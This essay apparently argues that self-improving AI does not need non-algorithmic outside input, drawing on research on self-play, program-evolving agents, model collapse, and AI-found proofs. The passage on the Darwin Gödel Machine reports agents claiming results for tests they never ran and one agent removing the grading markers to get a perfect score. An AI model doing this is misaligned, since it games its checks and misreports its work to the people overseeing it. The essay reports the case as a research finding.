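Finzi and colleagues tested how much structure simple computations can create. They used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, where a fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result:

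- With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so there was little to learn.
- With rule 30, they made no progress, so the result looked random to them.
- With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and they learned a lot of structure.

The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation, so computation alone doesn't guarantee anything useful to learn. Finzi and colleagues also proved that the output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks almost random to any observer with a realistic time limit, and has almost no structure to learn. But some very simple programs produce data with a lot of learnable structure.

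Observers with less computing power may even have to learn more. In an experiment with rule 54, models with enough computing power seem to have learned to apply the rule step by step, which takes only a short program. Models without enough had to learn about the patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide. A model can also learn a method that the source of its data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the models only part of the table. The models learned to infer the missing probabilities from the sequences, which the program never had to do.

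These results support the view that one step, or none, is enough. They are also relevant to Ewert's idea that all problem-solving is halting detection. Practical questions usually have a deadline, and an algorithm can always find out whether a program halts within a trillion steps by running it. Answering sooner is the difficult part, and it requires knowing the structure of the problem, which computation can reveal. A designer can therefore be much better at such questions than its parent without knowing any more digits of Omega.

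Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) examined how epiplexity relates to performance on new tasks, a link they considered largely untested. They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, and the models trained on text with higher epiplexity usually did better on other tasks (a correlation of 0.88), though five cases aren't many. When they used epiplexity to choose the training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, its average score was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection. The measure seems to track something useful, but the gain was small.

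A more direct test is whether a system can learn about the real world from computation alone. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small models together from random weights. One wrote programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first earned rewards for programs whose output continued what the second had recently been learning. Neither trained on natural data, although the researchers used some text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. As training went on, the second model steadily got better at predicting real text, images, music and speech.

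Random programs did much worse. The researchers found simple sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7 among the outputs of 164 million of them, but no Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The trained generator had found one by round 512. The epiplexity of its output also grew, so the computation was producing more for the other model to learn. These models had fewer than 25 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how well the method would work with larger ones.

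Cowsik and colleagues point out that such a system can't learn facts about a particular world without some contact with it. No amount of computation on random programs would reveal the height of Mount Everest. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) also argue that language models trained on their own output need new information from outside, since they often stop improving after a few rounds. But outside information doesn't have to be non-algorithmic. A model could get the height of Mount Everest from a surveying instrument that runs on an ordinary computer chip.

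## What self-improving AI systems show about outside input

Besides measurements, AI systems that improve programs, including their own, receive computing power, random numbers, verifiers, data and human ideas from outside. We can ask whether each of these has to be non-algorithmic or just comes from somewhere else.

Computing power is the easiest outside input to classify as algorithmic. A faster chip lets a program try more possibilities before a deadline, but a Turing machine could carry out every step.

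Random numbers usually come from a formula that turns a short starting number into a long sequence with no obvious pattern, so they are algorithmic. Some machines take the starting number from electrical noise, which may be truly random. Levin's results imply that even true randomness is very unlikely to supply answers about whether programs halt. Most searches work just as well with numbers from the formula.

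A verifier can be a small program. One example is the kernel of Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. The kernel is a short section of Lean's code that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Other verifiers are experiments, such as a laboratory test of a new protein. Their results come from nature, and physicists don't know whether nature does anything a Turing machine couldn't reproduce.

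Data and ideas mostly come from people. The text that a language model learns from is a finite file, like the blueprint of a thinking machine, so calling it non-algorithmic is a claim about how people came to write it. The same is true of a researcher's choice of problem or suggestion about method. An AI system's need for people would therefore support the regress argument only if we already assumed that human thought is non-algorithmic. Otherwise, the system may just depend on an algorithm that runs in human brains.

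A more useful test is to replace the human contribution with a program's output and see whether the system still works. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, was first trained on human games of Go. AlphaZero replaced them with games against itself and played better, so it didn't need human games, let alone non-algorithmic ones. If a system fails without people, however, that shows only that this particular program was a poor substitute, and another might do better.

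### The bootstrap fallacy

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a widespread belief among AI researchers that a machine can't keep improving itself without limit. They called the contrary view the "bootstrap fallacy". The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a field of research, had listed self-improvement as a topic, but fifty years of attempts had failed. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area fixed in advance, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

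Two programs by Douglas Lenat came closest to self-improvement. AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics, and Eurisko could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Hall argues that they stalled because each new structure a program builds adds possible next steps, until there are too many for it to search.

A theoretical argument also suggested that a useful learner has to be narrow. Any learner must favour some conclusions over others before it has seen much evidence. Strong preferences let it learn quickly, but only on problems they happen to fit. If its preferences are weak, it learns too slowly to handle sizeable problems.

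Hall answered that this is true of individual scientists but not of science as a whole. A person with the wrong preferences for a problem may never solve it, but a community can try many different preferences until one works. If we could build a machine as able as a research scientist, we could build a community of them. He added that evolution faces the same growing search as AM and, by the same reasoning, should have stopped at single-celled life.

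This doesn't prove that self-improvement can go on without limit, since science may have a limit it hasn't reached yet. Scientists also keep getting new measurements, which AM did not. But the bootstrap fallacy was only a generalisation from failures, and Hall gives good reasons not to trust it. Neither side's evidence concerned anything non-algorithmic. AM needed a better way to choose its next steps, and another program might have supplied one.

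Hall expected the first human-level AI systems to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Instead, programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well, which is why researchers could go back to Lenat's project.

### Programs that rewrite programs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They started with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The system then repeated these steps:

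1. Pick an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original one.
2. Get that agent to change its own Python code.
3. Test the new agent on a set of programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had gained better editing tools and now produced several solutions and chose among them.

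The archive kept mediocre agents as well as good ones, and some of the mediocre ones had excellent descendants, much as a harmful mutation in Avida came just before EQU evolved. Progress was much slower when the researchers kept only the latest agent. It was also slower when one unchanging agent made all the changes, so the agents in the full system had become better at improving agents.

People still wrote the first agent and the test problems, and the language model inside the agents never changed. The experiment replaced only the engineer who thinks of improvements to the agent's code.

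It also showed that a search improves whatever its verifier measures, which may not be what the researchers wanted. The agents sometimes reported the results of tests they had never run, so the researchers tried to get the system to fix this and scored its attempts using markers in the record of each run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same kind of search to algorithms. Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the best programs become examples for later proposals. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method had needed since 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution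 in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve also made one component of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this is a small example of a system speeding up the production of its own successor. People chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, but AlphaEvolve found the solutions, including the 48-multiplication method, which nobody had known before.

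In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues, the model sets its own exercises, so people don't have to. It writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then has to infer one of the three items from the other two. For example, given the program and the output, it has to find an input that produces that output. It gets no reward for setting a task that it always or never solves, so training favors tasks that it solves only some of the time.

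The first task was a program that returned its input. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on coding and mathematics tests by about 10 percentage points, to just over 50%. This was slightly better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. The model had already learned from human text before the experiment began. Cowsik and colleagues later removed that contribution too, though only with very small models.

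### When models train on their own output

A system that can set its own exercises may still get worse if it learns from text it generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text from the first, and so on. The text got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval churches had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

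Suppose a word occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and we collect 1,000 sentences at random. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a model that only copies the frequencies in its data will never use the word, and neither will any model that learns from it. Each generation loses some rare words this way.

This result depends on throwing away the old data each time, so it is weaker evidence for the need for continued outside input than it looks. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues instead added each generation's text to the existing data. The models no longer collapsed, and the researchers proved that in a simple mathematical case the error stays below a fixed limit however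 many generations there are, though this doesn't mean that the models improve.

To improve, an AI system needs something that separates good output from bad. Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that even an imperfect verifier can do this. Absolute Zero's interpreter has the same role. It is external to the model, but it is an ordinary program.

Hector Zenil gave a more general argument in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026). He proves that if the share of fresh outside data shrinks towards zero, a model that learns only from samples of its own output loses variety, and its picture of the world drifts at random. He argues that training with imperfect verifiers causes similar problems, and concludes that such models need continued grounding in something outside themselves.

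Zenil is probably right about models that can learn only from their own sentences. But the systems that have improved most had something else to learn from, such as the rules of chess or a proof checker. His remedy is to combine language models with methods that search for short programs that could have produced the data. That remedy is also an algorithm, so his argument doesn't support the view that the outside help must be non-algorithmic, and he doesn't claim it does.

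### Results that models found alone

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers. According to Anthropic, the human input came from Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician. He asked the model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and left all the mathematical decisions to it. The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and checked ideas against known values. The second attempt didn't prove the hypothesis, but it produced the new bound.

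Without Sumner's second contribution, the model would have stopped without a result. But that contribution is also among the easiest for a human to hand over to a machine, since a one-line program can print "try again".

The next case didn't need even that. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the guest-list problem, has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of guests, n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent o(n) becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. For example, if the exponent were n divided by its base-2 logarithm, it would be about 102 for 1,024 guests, instead of 1,024. The algorithm also counts how many guest lists satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem, and it makes no random choices.

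An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, generating about 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

"No human input" describes only the search. The model had learned from human writing, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had also posed the question by proposing the hypothesis around 25 years ago. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking.

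*AI is not enough* can therefore trace this algorithm back to people, through the model, its training program and the programmers. That chain is real, but it doesn't support step 4 of the post's argument, that no algorithm can find the next improvement. Here an algorithm found something that the specialists had looked for without success, and that many of them had come to believe didn't exist.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Ewert's prediction

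Ewert predicts that AI will never match human cognitive ability, because people can build only halting detectors weaker than their own. In Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, he says that language models impress him but that he expected their progress, since AI can keep getting more sophisticated without overtaking people. Testing this would require a halting question that an AI system could answer and people couldn't.

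The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is such a question. It concerns how the prime numbers thin out. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A formula gives a good estimate of how many primes there are below any number, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is never far wrong.

The connection with halting comes from Jeffrey Lagarias, who proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is true if and only if every positive whole number n satisfies

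σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.3. We can write a program that checks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first number that breaks the rule. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether the program would ever stop.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step.

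One of Ewert's three possible answers is that a person deserves the credit. Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, and thought Alpöge had played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasted this long collaboration with the 377 results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

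This is a fair point about the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It doesn't hold for 3-SAT. We can turn that case into a halting question as well, by writing a program that searches all possible Lean proofs and halts if it finds one that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Specialists didn't know whether this program would halt. A model with no human guiding it showed that it does.

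Another answer is that people might have settled the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day as Alpöge, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages, on which he had worked for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found it credible. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says mathematicians are still working through it. If Masullo's proof can be completed, people could have settled the hypothesis without AI, and we can say at most that Claude and Alpöge settled it first.

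Ewert's best answer is probably that people can follow the proof, so they could have found it. At first they couldn't follow it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But people's understanding has been improving quickly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a rewritten version from November 25 that has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's own guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen statements unproved. On December 2, Olga Holtz published a six-page note on the central idea, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents as the first version people can really read.

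These people had help from AI. Claude helped shorten the proof, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems. More importantly, following a proof is much easier than finding one. Lean's kernel can follow all 17 million lines, but nobody thinks it could have found them.

The kernel raises another problem for Ewert's argument. He holds that a detector can only confirm that less powerful detectors are correct. That may be true if it has to confirm *every* answer the other detector could give. But if the other detector supplies a proof with each answer, a far weaker program can check the answers one at a time. People who build an AI system that writes proofs don't need to know in advance that it will always be right. They only need a good checker, which can be simple. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how he wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability,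 after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the existing checkers.

Ewert could still reply that "could have found it" refers to what people can do in principle, with unlimited time and paper. A person could then write out every possible Lean proof in order of length and eventually reach this one, but a very short program could do the same. If we count everything a mind or machine would eventually settle, that program matches people on the Riemann hypothesis, 3-SAT and every other question that has a proof in Lean. To rank people above it, Ewert would have to find halting questions that people could settle and no program could, which he can't do while holding that human problem-solving is an algorithm.

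Ewert could say instead that people rank above every program they could *build*. This is consistent, but people could build the proof-searching program, and we know of no halting question that people have settled and the program never would. The claim also loses its practical importance. Even if AI systems solved every problem sooner than people did, for as long as there were people, Ewert could still say that people were more intelligent in principle. But his prediction that there will be no singularity was supposed to rule out AI systems like that.

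Systems that people built have now answered halting questions that their builders could not, so Ewert's prediction is hard to defend on any reading that we can test. This does not show that Claude is better than people at everything, because a detector can succeed on one program and fail on others that people find easy.

### Did the proof need a new kind of insight?

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. A defender of continued non-algorithmic input might have expected a different outcome. Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said the hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics,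 or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, Tao suggested that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050.

Zador says he isn't a mathematician, and it is early to judge a proof that few people understand. A number theorist quoted in Torres's summary says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so the search started from an enormous stock of human work. Holtz's six pages may also turn out to contain an idea that everyone would call deep, which either Alpöge or a program would have contributed. Still, the case shows that an expert's feeling that a problem is beyond any search is poor evidence that it is.

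Claude has since worked on a problem about the limits of algorithms. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes its proof of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns a quantity called the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The proof shows that as tables grow, no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Lean accepted the proof before any mathematician had checked it.

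### How much people still steer

Designing a better AI system differs from proving a theorem because no kernel can certify that one design is better than another. We would therefore expect people to matter most here, and they do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind's account in October was less dramatic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

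The two figures don't contradict each other, because one measures who leads a piece of work, as judged by a model, and the other measures whether a person had any part in a change. By either measure, AI research in 2026 depends heavily on people.

If the human share stopped falling at some point, however good the models became, and the remaining tasks all called for the same peculiar ability, that would be some evidence that AI systems need continued non-algorithmic input. So far, the human share at Anthropic has fallen quickly. People may also steer for reasons unrelated to ability. A company may want a person to approve a change because it doesn't trust the model, or because someone has to take responsibility.

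Some outside inputs will limit self-improvement even if people eventually contribute nothing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, examines how fast the process could go. Many models of it use an equation of the form

growth rate of A = k × A^r

where A is the capability of AI and k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite moment. With r = 2, for example, and suitable units, A is 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years, and has no finite value after a full year.

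*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this ignores the time it takes to build each system. If every generation takes six months, only 20 generations fit into ten years, and capability stays finite however much each one adds. To reach infinity in a finite time, the generations would have to keep getting shorter without limit, like the operations of the Turing machine that keeps speeding up. Real generations can't do that, because training and testing a model take time on physical machines. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. The limit comes from chips, electricity and experiments, and it would be the same whether ideas came from people or programs.
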